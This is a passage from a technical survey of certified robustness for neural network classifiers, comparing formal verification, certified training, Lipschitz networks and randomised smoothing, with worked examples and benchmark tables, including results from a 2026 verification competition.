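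These radii do not have the guarantee of ordinary smoothing. The confidence bound covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the base model's real votes. Lin and colleagues bound this difference only when the logits vary little, and their bound includes a constant whose value they do not give. Their results suggest the difference can be very large. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on clean pictures, the method reported 85.4% of pictures as correct with a positive radius, while 100,000 real votes per picture supported this for only 8.4%. Sampling error is far too small to explain the gap, so most of these pictures do not have the claimed majority among the base model's votes.

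## Verification as a lower bound on the worst-case margin

Formal verification uses a network's weights to compute a lower bound on the margin over every input in an allowed region. Lipschitz certificates and randomised smoothing instead start from the margin at one input and limit how quickly it can shrink. Verification works on ordinary networks, without special layers or added noise, and its guarantee is deterministic. However, verifying a single prediction can take minutes or hours and may end without an answer.

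### The worst-case margin

Suppose a network gives an input the label w, and the input can change to any x′ in a region B. For images, B is usually the set of pictures in which no pixel value has moved by more than ε. The worst-case margin is the smallest lead that w has over any rival j anywhere in B:

min over x′ in B and j ≠ w of (s_w(x′) − s_j(x′)).

If this number is positive, no change within B can alter the label. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) poses the same problem with the correct label in place of w, because a mislabelled picture cannot count towards certified accuracy.

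The exact minimum is hard to find, so many verifiers compute a lower bound on it. If the bound is positive, no change within B can alter the label. A negative bound doesn't show whether such a change exists. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a prediction that some change within B can alter. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case with a proof or a counterexample.

A Lipschitz certificate also gives a lower bound on the worst-case margin. If each coordinate can move by up to ε, the bound is m − 2Lε, which depends only on the margin m at the starting point and one constant L for the whole network. The small network from earlier, with hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and scores h₁ + h₂ and h₁ + 0.2, has a margin of 0.8 at (1, 0). For ε = 0.3, its exact ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 2 gives a lower bound of 0.8 − 2 × 2 × 0.3 = −0.4, which is negative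 and so doesn't certify the label.

### Interval bounds

The simplest verifier is interval bound propagation (IBP). It takes a range for each input and computes a range for every unit in turn, ending with the scores. Melis and colleagues write each range as a centre and a radius. A layer processes the centres as ordinary inputs and multiplies the radii by the absolute values of its weights. ReLU then acts on the two ends of each range.

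In the small network, both inputs have a radius of 0.3, so x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each have a centre of 1 and a radius of 0.6. Both hidden units therefore lie between 0.4 and 1.6. The first score lies between 0.8 and 3.2, and the second between 0.6 and 1.8. Subtracting the largest second score from the smallest first score gives a lower bound of −1.0 on the worst-case margin. Because this bound is negative, the calculation doesn't prove that the label stays the same either.

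No input can produce that −1.0, because h₁ would have to be 0.4 in one score and 1.6 in the other. If we subtract the scores before bounding them, h₁ cancels and the lead becomes h₂ − 0.2. Since h₂ is at least 0.4, the lead is at least 0.2, and the label is certified. This bound is exact, because the input (0.7, 0.3) gives scores of 1.4 and 1.2. Bounding the difference certifies every change smaller than the true limit of 0.4, while bounding the two scores separately certifies changes only up to about 0.13.

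Subtracting first fixes the problem only in the last layer. The units in every hidden layer also depend on the same inputs, but IBP lets each unit take its worst value independently. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains how the overestimate grows as loose ranges pass through further layers. Solving an optimisation problem for each unit's smallest and largest values is more precise because it can account for these dependencies, but it requires far more computation.

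### Linear bounds for ReLU

CROWN (2018) keeps track of dependencies by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If a unit's input keeps the same sign throughout B, ReLU is linear there and needs no approximation. In the small network, both hidden units stay active, so CROWN also finds the exact worst margin of 0.2.

The approximation is for unstable units, whose input z ranges from a negative value l to a positive value u. The upper line, u × (z − l)/(u − l), joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. For the lower line, CROWN uses the constant 0 if −l ≥ u, and the line z otherwise.

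The program then works backwards from the lead of w over one rival, one layer at a time, until only the inputs remain. It replaces each unit with its lower line if the unit adds to the lead and its upper line if it subtracts from the lead. The result is a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the true lead, and its minimum over a box is easy to compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that such a bound is sound because the network's real outputs are a subset of those the lines allow, so a margin that is positive on the larger set is also positive on the real one.

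A single input x between −1 and 1 is enough to show where precision is lost. Suppose the winner's lead is

0.2 + 2 × ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x.

The lead equals 0.2 + x for positive x and 0.2 for negative x, so the worst-case margin is 0.2. Interval bounds give a lower bound of 0.2 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −1.8. CROWN replaces ReLU(x) with the lower bound 0 and ReLU(−x) with the upper bound (1 − x)/2. The lead is therefore at least −0.3 − x/2, which falls to −0.8 at x = 1.

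The lower line can be αx for any α between 0 and 1, not only 0 or x, because all of these lines stay below ReLU. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. In the example, the best slope is ¼, which cancels the terms in x and leaves a lower bound of −0.3. No slope gives a higher bound, because the upper line for ReLU(−x) is 0.5 at x = 0, where the true value is 0.

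### Exact encodings

Mixed-integer programming avoids this loss by giving each unstable ReLU a switch t that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input is z, with range l to u, and its output is h, four inequalities describe it exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u × t, h ≤ z − l × (1 − t).

The inequalities force h to equal z when t is 1 and to be zero when t is 0. The solver receives these inequalities, the network's weights and the limits on the input, and returns the exact worst-case margin and an input that attains it. Other solvers, developed from programs for logical satisfiability, search for an input at which the lead is zero or negative, or prove that none exists.

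Exact search takes a lot of computation because 100 unstable units have 2¹⁰⁰ possible switch settings. Solvers rule out most settings without trying them, partly by letting t take fractional values to get a quick bound. That bound is tighter when l and u are close to the unit's true range, so exact methods also benefit from good approximate ones.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Brau and colleagues give this result as the reason complete verification is too slow for real-time use on networks of interesting size. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast method for finding solutions in every case would also solve a large class of other problems with no known fast method. Here a solution is an input in B that changes the label.

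Encoding a logical puzzle in a network shows why verification is difficult. Let each input range from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The expression 1 − ReLU(b − a − c) equals 1 when "a or not b or c" is true and 0 when it is false. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero excludes values in between. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any input satisfies every condition could therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind.

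*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test networks built on this principle. The designers know which half of the underlying puzzles have a solution, so they can also use the networks to find mistakes in verifiers.

### Branch and bound

The most successful verifiers combine quick bounds with an exact search:

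1. Compute a lower bound on the lead over each rival. If every bound is positive, certify the label.
2. Otherwise, run an attack. If it finds an input in B that changes the label, return it as a counterexample.
3. If neither step settles the question, choose an unstable ReLU and split the problem in two, one part where the unit is active and one where it is inactive.
4. Compute new bounds for each part, discard the parts that are now certified, and keep splitting the rest.

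A split makes one ReLU exactly linear and can narrow the ranges of others. In the one-input example, the sign of x determines whether each ReLU is active, so one split makes both linear. The lead is 0.2 + x when x is positive and 0.2 when x is negative. It is positive in both parts, so both are certified.

| Method | Lower bound on the lead, one-input example |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −1.8 |
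| CROWN | −0.8 |
| CROWN with the best slope | −0.3 |
| One split, then linear bounds | 0.2 |

With exact arithmetic, the process always finishes on a ReLU network, because there are only finitely many units to split. In practice, it often runs out of time first and returns "unknown".

In deeper layers, the condition that a unit is active does not correspond to a simple range of inputs, so the bounding step could easily ignore it. The verifier α,β-CROWN includes the condition through a penalty with an adjustable weight β. In the part where x is positive, the lead is 0.2 + x, but its computed lower bound would fall to −0.8 if the calculation still included x = −1. Subtracting β × x can only lower the lead where x is positive, so a lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on the lead there. With β = 1, the expression is 0.2 everywhere, and the bound is exact again.

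α,β-CROWN processes many parts at once on a graphics processor. According to Ladner and colleagues, it also adds further inequalities, known as cutting planes, that exclude impossible combinations of units. For smaller networks it can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, using ranges that α-CROWN has already tightened.

### From a yes-or-no answer to a radius

A verifier checks one fixed ε, but Brau and colleagues note that repeated calls to a complete verifier can also find a radius. Suppose we know that the small network's limit lies between 0 and 1. The verifier finds a counterexample at 0.5, certifies 0.25 and 0.375, finds counterexamples at 0.4375 and 0.40625, and certifies 0.390625. These six calls narrow the range to between 0.391 and 0.406, which contains the true limit of 0.4, and each further call halves the range.

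An incomplete verifier can serve the same purpose if the search treats "unknown" as a failure. The radius is still sound, but it may be much too small. With separate interval bounds on the two scores, the search would end at about 0.13. Each step requires solving a new verification problem, and the problems closest to the true limit often take the longest.

### Training on the worst-case margin

Adversarial training computes the loss on the most harmful input an attack can find, which may be less harmful than the true worst case. Certified training computes the loss from a lower bound on the worst-case margin, so the result is never below the true worst-case loss. In the small network, cross-entropy is 0.37 for the ordinary margin of 0.8, 0.60 for the bound of 0.2, and 1.31 for the looser bound of −1.0. To reduce the certified loss, training has to make the network robust in a way that the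 chosen bounds can prove.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found that tighter bounds trained worse networks, contrary to what one would expect. They measured the tightness of several methods by how many predictions each could certify, over a range of radii, on an ordinarily trained network for handwritten digits. They then trained the same network design with each method at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3.

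| Bounds used in training | Tightness score | Share certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Intervals at unstable units only | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| Intervals for hidden layers, CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (parallel upper and lower lines) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues prove that, with a perfect training algorithm, a method whose bounds are always tighter could never do worse. They therefore attribute the result to the difficulty of optimising the tighter bounds. CROWN's lower line is one source of this difficulty. If a unit's input z ranges from −1 to 1, the line is the constant 0. If the upper end rises slightly above 1, the line becomes z, and the bound at z = −1 drops from 0 to −1. A tiny change in the weights can thus make the loss jump, and the gradient does not capture this jump. DeepZ has no such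 jumps, but its loss depends on the weights in a more complicated way than the interval loss does.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) addresses the jumps by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. With this smoothing, training with tight bounds outperformed the leading methods on the same network design in many settings. This supports the view that the earlier failures came from optimisation rather than from the tight bounds themselves.

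Most leading methods have instead kept interval bounds but reduced their influence. SABR applies them to a smaller box around an adversarial example. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the adversarial and interval losses, while CC-IBP averages the margins. For the small network with separately bounded scores, an attack finds a margin of 0.2 and the intervals give −1.0, so averaging them with a 10% weight on the intervals gives a training margin of 0.08. The losses used by these methods can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so any guarantee requires running a verifier after training, usually with branch and bound.

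*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) adds an adversarially trained network as a teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's features just before the last layer, while one of the combined losses keeps the student verifiable. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised ordinary accuracy by 1.8 percentage points and certified accuracy by 0.9. At 8/255, ordinary accuracy still improved, but certified accuracy did not clearly change. Branch and bound certified correct labels on 1.2% of 500 test images for the teacher and 64.4% for its student.

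Better tuning changed the results as much as new losses did. Kaulen and colleagues tuned all the training settings together, with 300 trials for each benchmark, and compared methods across the full range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. Plain IBP and CROWN-IBP, an older method that moves from CROWN to interval bounds during training, did much better than originally reported. The newer SABR and MTL-IBP still led at 2/255, but all four methods were close at 8/255, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

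They chose the settings using the test images, as is common in the field. When they repeated part of the search on separate validation images, every method's results were worse, so published figures probably overstate how well these networks do on new data. Verifying one set of MTL-IBP networks took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours without changing which networks came out best.

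### The 2026 competition

The yearly verification competition runs every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. In July 2026, its main track had 3,373 cases on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 cases (94%), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers had built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second, solving 92%.

| Test problems | Parameters | Time limit per case | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
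|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Convolutional networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The overall share is weak evidence about networks in general, because the benchmark designers chose the cases. Almost a third of the cases come from the sentence filters, which have a single hidden layer of 128 units. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its cases allow changes to only one pixel. A deliberately simple entry, which ran an attack and then computed CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without any splitting, solved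 46% of all cases.

Networks trained for certification can still be hard to verify. The benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 cases from six such networks, and 2,994 remained unsettled after 1,000 seconds each. The competition used 60 of these cases, deliberately overrepresenting hard ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them within the limit of about six minutes each.

### Transformers

Standard attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for every input, but a verifier only has to bound it within B, where its values are limited. Tight bounds are hard to get because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and passes the results through softmax. The verifier therefore needs linear bounds for products and exponentials as well as for ReLU. α,β-CROWN supports such functions, and a recent extension lets it split them during branch and bound.

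The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and three attention heads. Their designers replaced layer normalisation with a simpler operation and allowed each pixel value to move by only 1/255. The networks classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The designers removed the pictures whose label a strong attack could change and those that simple linear bounds could already certify, so α,β-CROWN solved 61.5% of the pictures that remained. Language models in common use have billions of parameters, tens of thousands of times as many as these networks.

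Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases and received no penalty. This does not show that the proofs are correct. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because its designers removed nearly every case with a known counterexample.

### Wrong answers and rounding

A correct answer in the competition earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one result counted as incorrect. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94 and a new tool called Agate had 955. Vibecheck and the third-placed tool, PyRAT, had none. These counts combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples. Agate's developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that wrote them out.

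The competition can detect a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample or the designers know the answer in advance. α,β-CROWN's one incorrect result came from a benchmark built to catch false proofs, in which the designers had hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. Another entrant, SobolBox, estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and local searches. This range can be too narrow, which would overstate the worst-case margin, and its author describes the resulting proofs as unsound. SobolBox solved every instance in two benchmarks without a mistake but had two incorrect results on a third.

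Rounding complicates both proofs and counterexamples, as it does Lipschitz and smoothing certificates. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a label safe while another refuted it with an input slightly outside B, and both answers could count as correct.

Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to lie strictly within the stated limits. The organisers run the network on that input using one fixed version of the software. If the scores miss the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot be used as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed software also rounds, so the rule makes borderline decisions repeatable but not necessarily correct.

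Some verifiers account for rounding errors in their own calculations. PyRAT's developers state that its bounds do so when the program runs on a CPU.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but they usually have to take a proof on trust. Several groups are developing verifiers that write out each proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require this of every entrant.

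## The three approaches compared on the same tasks

Formal verification measures how robust a network already is, while the other two approaches also change the classifier. A Lipschitz constraint affects how the network is trained, and smoothing replaces the network's single answer with a vote. Brau and colleagues list verification as a method that certifies robustness but doesn't increase it.

| | Lipschitz network | Randomised smoothing | Formal verification |
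|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier certified | The network in use | The vote over noisy copies | The network in use |
| Usual norm | ℓ2, with some ℓ∞ designs | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
| Certainty | Deterministic, apart from rounding | Up to a failure probability, usually 0.1% | Deterministic, apart from rounding and software errors |
| Access needed | Weights and control of training | Outputs only | Weights and the formula of every layer |
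| Cost per input | One run of the network | Usually 10,000 to 100,000 runs | From under a second to hours |
| Size reached | 2 billion parameters | 857 million parameters | Mostly a few million parameters |

A smoothing certificate does not cover the original network's answer. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) stresses this for text classifiers, where the size of a change is the number of edits. Its Lipschitz method certifies the original classifier in one run. The paper compares this with a smoothing method that certifies a vote over randomly edited texts.

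Smoothing needs the least access to the model. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) points out that it works even on a model that users can reach only through an online interface, while methods that use the weights often need adapting when a new kind of layer appears. The model must still tolerate noise, which usually takes special training or a denoiser. The 857 million parameters in the table combine a denoiser of 552 million and a classifier of 305 million, which *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses on ImageNet. Verifiers have settled cases on a network of 138 million parameters, but some of those cases allowed only one pixel to change.

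When all the votes agree, doubling the number of noisy copies cuts smoothing's failure probability from 0.1% to 0.0001% at the same radius. Doubling is a smaller increase than Hu and colleagues suggest when they argue that even a 0.1% failure probability rules smoothing out where security is critical, and that lowering it requires many more copies.

Deterministic certificates can fail too. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to the certificates of a formally verified program, which arise because the program computes in exact arithmetic while the deployed network rounds. Someone who controls the weights can exploit this to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray proposes separately bounding how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the certified ball.

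### Why published figures seldom line up

The different norms are the largest obstacle to comparing the approaches. Converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius means dividing it by the square root of the number of input values, about 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image.

| ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ guarantee, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ guarantee, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (0.14) | 0.65/255 | 0.09/255 |
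| 108/255 (0.42) | 1.95/255 | 0.28/255 |
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 0.66/255 |
| 1.74 | 8/255 | 1.1/255 |

To cover the common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74, about twelve times the 36/255 at which researchers usually compare Lipschitz networks. Converting in the other direction is just as wasteful. An ℓ∞ certificate for 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, because a change of that length might fall entirely on one input value. An ℓ2 certificate also holds in ℓ1 at the same radius, since a change is never longer in ℓ2 than in ℓ1.

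Results in the same norm can still differ because some studies report all certified predictions and others report only those that are also correct. In an ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing certified 70.1% of predictions at a radius of 0.14, but only 56.1% were both certified and correct, so the choice of measure alone changes the result by 14 points. Smoothed classifiers also abstain and verifiers return "unknown", and both must be counted as failures for a fair comparison.

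Smoothing takes so much computation that researchers can test only a limited number of pictures. Most studies use at most 1,000, according to Hu and colleagues. Delattre and colleagues, for example, used 500 from ImageNet and 1,000 from CIFAR-10. With 500 pictures, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, compared with one point for the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. Many published improvements are smaller than 4.4 points.

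The same method can give different results when rerun. De Palma's training method, which learns from an adversarially trained teacher, originally certified 64.6% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. When Melis and colleagues reran it with their own teacher and settings, it certified 59.8%. They acknowledge that more tuning might close part of the gap.

### Certified accuracy in ℓ2

Among Lipschitz networks, LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracy in nearly every comparison that Hu and colleagues report. The table compares it with BRONet, which Lai and colleagues built from block reflector layers, and with AOL, an older design with nearly orthogonal layers. The last three columns give certified accuracy.

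| Dataset and network | Generated training images | Ordinary accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AOL, 136 million parameters | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet, 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
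| CIFAR-10, BRONet, 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, BRONet, 68 million | No | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt, 256 million | No | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100, BRONet, 68 million | Yes | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
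| Tiny-ImageNet, BRONet, 75 million | No | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, LipNeXt, 256 million | No | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On CIFAR-10, training with generated images matters more than the choice between BRONet and LipNeXt. BRONet trained with generated images has higher certified accuracy than every LipNeXt trained without them, at all three radii. A larger network can perform worse when training data are limited. Without generated images, the LipNeXt with 256 million parameters has lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii than the one with 64 million.

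On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters reaches 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. BRONet reaches 52.3% and 40.7% with only 86 million parameters, but it was trained with generated images that LipNeXt did not use. At a radius of 1.0, LipNeXt reaches 41.0% ordinary and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% certified accuracy for the earlier LiResNet. The two LipNeXt results come from separate networks, each trained for its own radius, so no single network is known to achieve both.

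Smoothing does better at every radius where the two can be compared. The figures below for radii 0.42 and 1.0 come from the 2023 tests of a diffusion denoiser in front of a vision transformer, and the figure for 0.14 comes from Zargarbashi and colleagues' test of a ResNet.

| Task | Best Lipschitz network | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.42 | 55.8% | at least 58.3% |
| ImageNet, radius 0.14 | 41.2% | 56.1% |
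| ImageNet, radius 1.0 | 22.4% | 51.6% |

The CIFAR-10 entry for smoothing is its result at a radius of 0.5, and its result at any smaller radius would be at least as high. Smoothing's lead is small on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it is far too large to be chance variation from small test sets. The base models differ, however, so the lead does not show that smoothing is the better certificate for a given network. Smoothing can use a vision transformer with ordinary attention, normally pretrained on a much larger image collection, and a Lipschitz network cannot. The test at 0.14 also allowed a failure probability of 5% instead of the usual 0.1%.

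The newer results, from 2026, can't safely be compared directly with those of standard smoothing. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5, with ordinary accuracies of 85.4% and 72.3%. It also reports a certified accuracy of 8.5% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25. That radius is 8σ, and certifying it from votes alone would take about ten quadrillion unanimous votes per picture, so the paper's radii must rest on more than the standard vote count.

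Other work tries to keep the accuracy of diffusion denoisers while running faster, or to fix their weaknesses. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion-based systems on ImageNet but certifies less. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the denoiser's tendency to misjudge heavy noise, which leaves the classifier with pictures unlike those it was trained on. Training the classifier to handle such pictures raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits at a radius of 1.25 to 92.0%, from a previous best of 89.8%.

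### Certified accuracy in ℓ∞

For ℓ∞ perturbations, most of the leading results on CIFAR-10 come from networks trained for certification and then checked by a verifier. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT trains a network to match the probabilities of an adversarially trained teacher while keeping the network's interval bounds tight.

| Method | Ordinary, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
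|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (IBP) | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| De Palma's method | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network designed for ℓ∞, is the exception. It leads by more than four points at 8/255 but trails AD-CERT by eight points at 2/255. On Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, it certifies 18.2%, compared with 28.2% for AD-CERT.

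In their work on detecting attacks, Zhang and colleagues note that converted ℓ2 certificates from smoothing have also achieved leading ℓ∞ results. The figures above allow a rough check on CIFAR-10, where an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43. The denoised classifier certified 58.3% at 0.5, so it certifies at least that much at 2/255, more than plain interval training or SortNet but less than the newer training methods. Its base model is far larger than the seven-layer networks those methods use. LipNeXt's 55.8% at 108/255 converts to a limit of 1.95/255, which puts it close to SortNet.

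The conversion is much less useful at 8/255, where it requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and on ImageNet, where even an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers a change of less than one brightness step per value.

### Tests on the same network

Separating the effect of the certificate from that of the base model requires running both methods on the same network. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues did this for segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025). They trained a 1-Lipschitz network on photographs of pets and certified its labels at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, first from its Lipschitz constant and then by smoothing. For smoothing, they used the best σ for each number of noisy copies and counted abstentions as errors.

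Smoothing certified more pixels than the Lipschitz constant did only when it used more than 1,000 noisy copies, which took about 2,000 times as long. So with enough computation, smoothing can give a stronger guarantee for the same weights, and better base models don't fully explain its lead elsewhere.

The Lipschitz certificate benefits here because a single limit on the attacker's ℓ2 change covers the whole picture. If one pixel's label has a certified radius of 0.06 and another's 0.08, changing both takes an ℓ2 change of at least √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.1. The program sorts the pixels by radius and counts how many labels an attacker could change within the limit.

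A second test used street scenes of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and a separate network for each method. The Lipschitz network had built-in constraints, and the smoothed network was unconstrained and trained with noise.

| ℓ2 radius | Certificate | Noisy copies | Pixels certified and correct | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz | none | 81.8% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.10 | Smoothing | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 s |
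| 0.10 | Smoothing | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | none | 77.3% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 60 | 38.9% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 s |

With enough copies, smoothing does better at both radii, but it takes about 600 times as long. This ratio does not apply to ordinary classification. Doubling the copies from 60 to 120 added only three seconds, so most of the time must be spent on other work, such as the statistical test for every pixel. Smoothing a classifier requires only one such test per picture, although it usually uses far more copies. Massena and colleagues also ran smoothing on only 100 pictures and the Lipschitz certificate on the whole test set.

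### Loose proofs and real fragility

Certified accuracy is lower than accuracy under attack partly because proofs fail on some robust predictions and partly because attacks fail on some fragile ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this gap is now small for a network trained to be provable, but such networks are still far behind the best uncertified ones. Four results show where the difference comes from.

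| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | Accuracy | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained network, under attack | 74% | |
| Melis and colleagues' seven-layer teacher, under attack | 42.0% | 32 points |
| Its certifiable student, under attack | 36.7% | 5.3 points |
| The same student, certified | 35.8% | 0.9 points |

A better verifier could recover only the last step, which is less than a point. The step from teacher to student is mostly real fragility, unless the attacks missed many weaknesses in the teacher. Teacher and student have the same architecture, so this step is roughly the robustness lost by making the network provable.

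The largest gap by far is between two uncertified networks. According to Brau and colleagues, the better one was trained on 300 million generated images with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its lead over the teacher therefore reflects data, computation and design, not proofs. It is unknown whether certified training could gain as much from the same resources. Generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 12 points in ℓ2, well short of the 32-point gap between the uncertified networks.

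At 2/255 the proof matters more, because 3.3 points separate the student's certified accuracy from its accuracy under attack.

Delattre and colleagues examined how much the layer-by-layer bound overstates a Lipschitz network's sensitivity by comparing the product of the layer constants with the steepest change they could find near a picture. For LiResNet, the product was 37 and the steepest change found was 22 after ordinary training. After training with noise at σ = 0.5, they were 6 and 4.8. Since the search can only underestimate the steepest change, the product was too large by a factor of at most 1.7 after ordinary training and 1.25 after training with noise. For a ResNet-110 trained with the same noise, the product was about 10 billion and the steepest change found was 19.

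The certificate becomes looser as the radius grows. When Massena and colleagues attacked their pet-segmentation network, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack widened as the allowed input change increased. One reason they give is that the certificate assumes an attacker can produce any combination of score changes up to the Lipschitz limit. Many of these combinations cannot result from any input change of the allowed size, and such combinations become more common as that size increases.

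### Combining the approaches

A Lipschitz network can serve as the base model for smoothing. On one CIFAR-10 network, a bound that combined the Lipschitz and smoothing certificates certified over five percentage points more pictures than either certificate alone. The combination needs a proven Lipschitz constant small enough to be useful. The figures for LiResNet and ResNet-110 show that only networks built to have such a constant have one.

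Verifiers can also run on Lipschitz networks, whose weights define an ordinary function. The Lipschitz certificate, which takes little compute, could certify predictions with wide margins, leaving the verifier only the rest. How much the verifier could add depends on how loose the Lipschitz bound is. On Tobler and colleagues' handwritten-digit network, a perfect verifier could have certified at most 1.72 percentage points more. The gain might be greater on harder tasks, but the largest Lipschitz networks have hundreds of times as many parameters as most networks in the verification competition.

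Zargarbashi and colleagues combine smoothing with a check that needs little computation. The check approves an input if a score computed from one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on unlabelled calibration pictures so that, on average, at most 5% of all future inputs are ones the check approves even though an attacker has changed their labels. This limit holds for attacks within the radius, but it is an average over inputs, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular input.

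| ImageNet, radius 0.14 | Predictions certified | Runs per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Cheap check alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Cheap check, then smoothing if it fails | 72.4% | 829 |

Each row uses fifty of its runs to choose the label, so the check itself takes only one run. The method in the last row certifies more inputs than smoothing because its check accepts some that smoothing would reject. Those extra inputs have only the average guarantee.

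### Which approach fits which use

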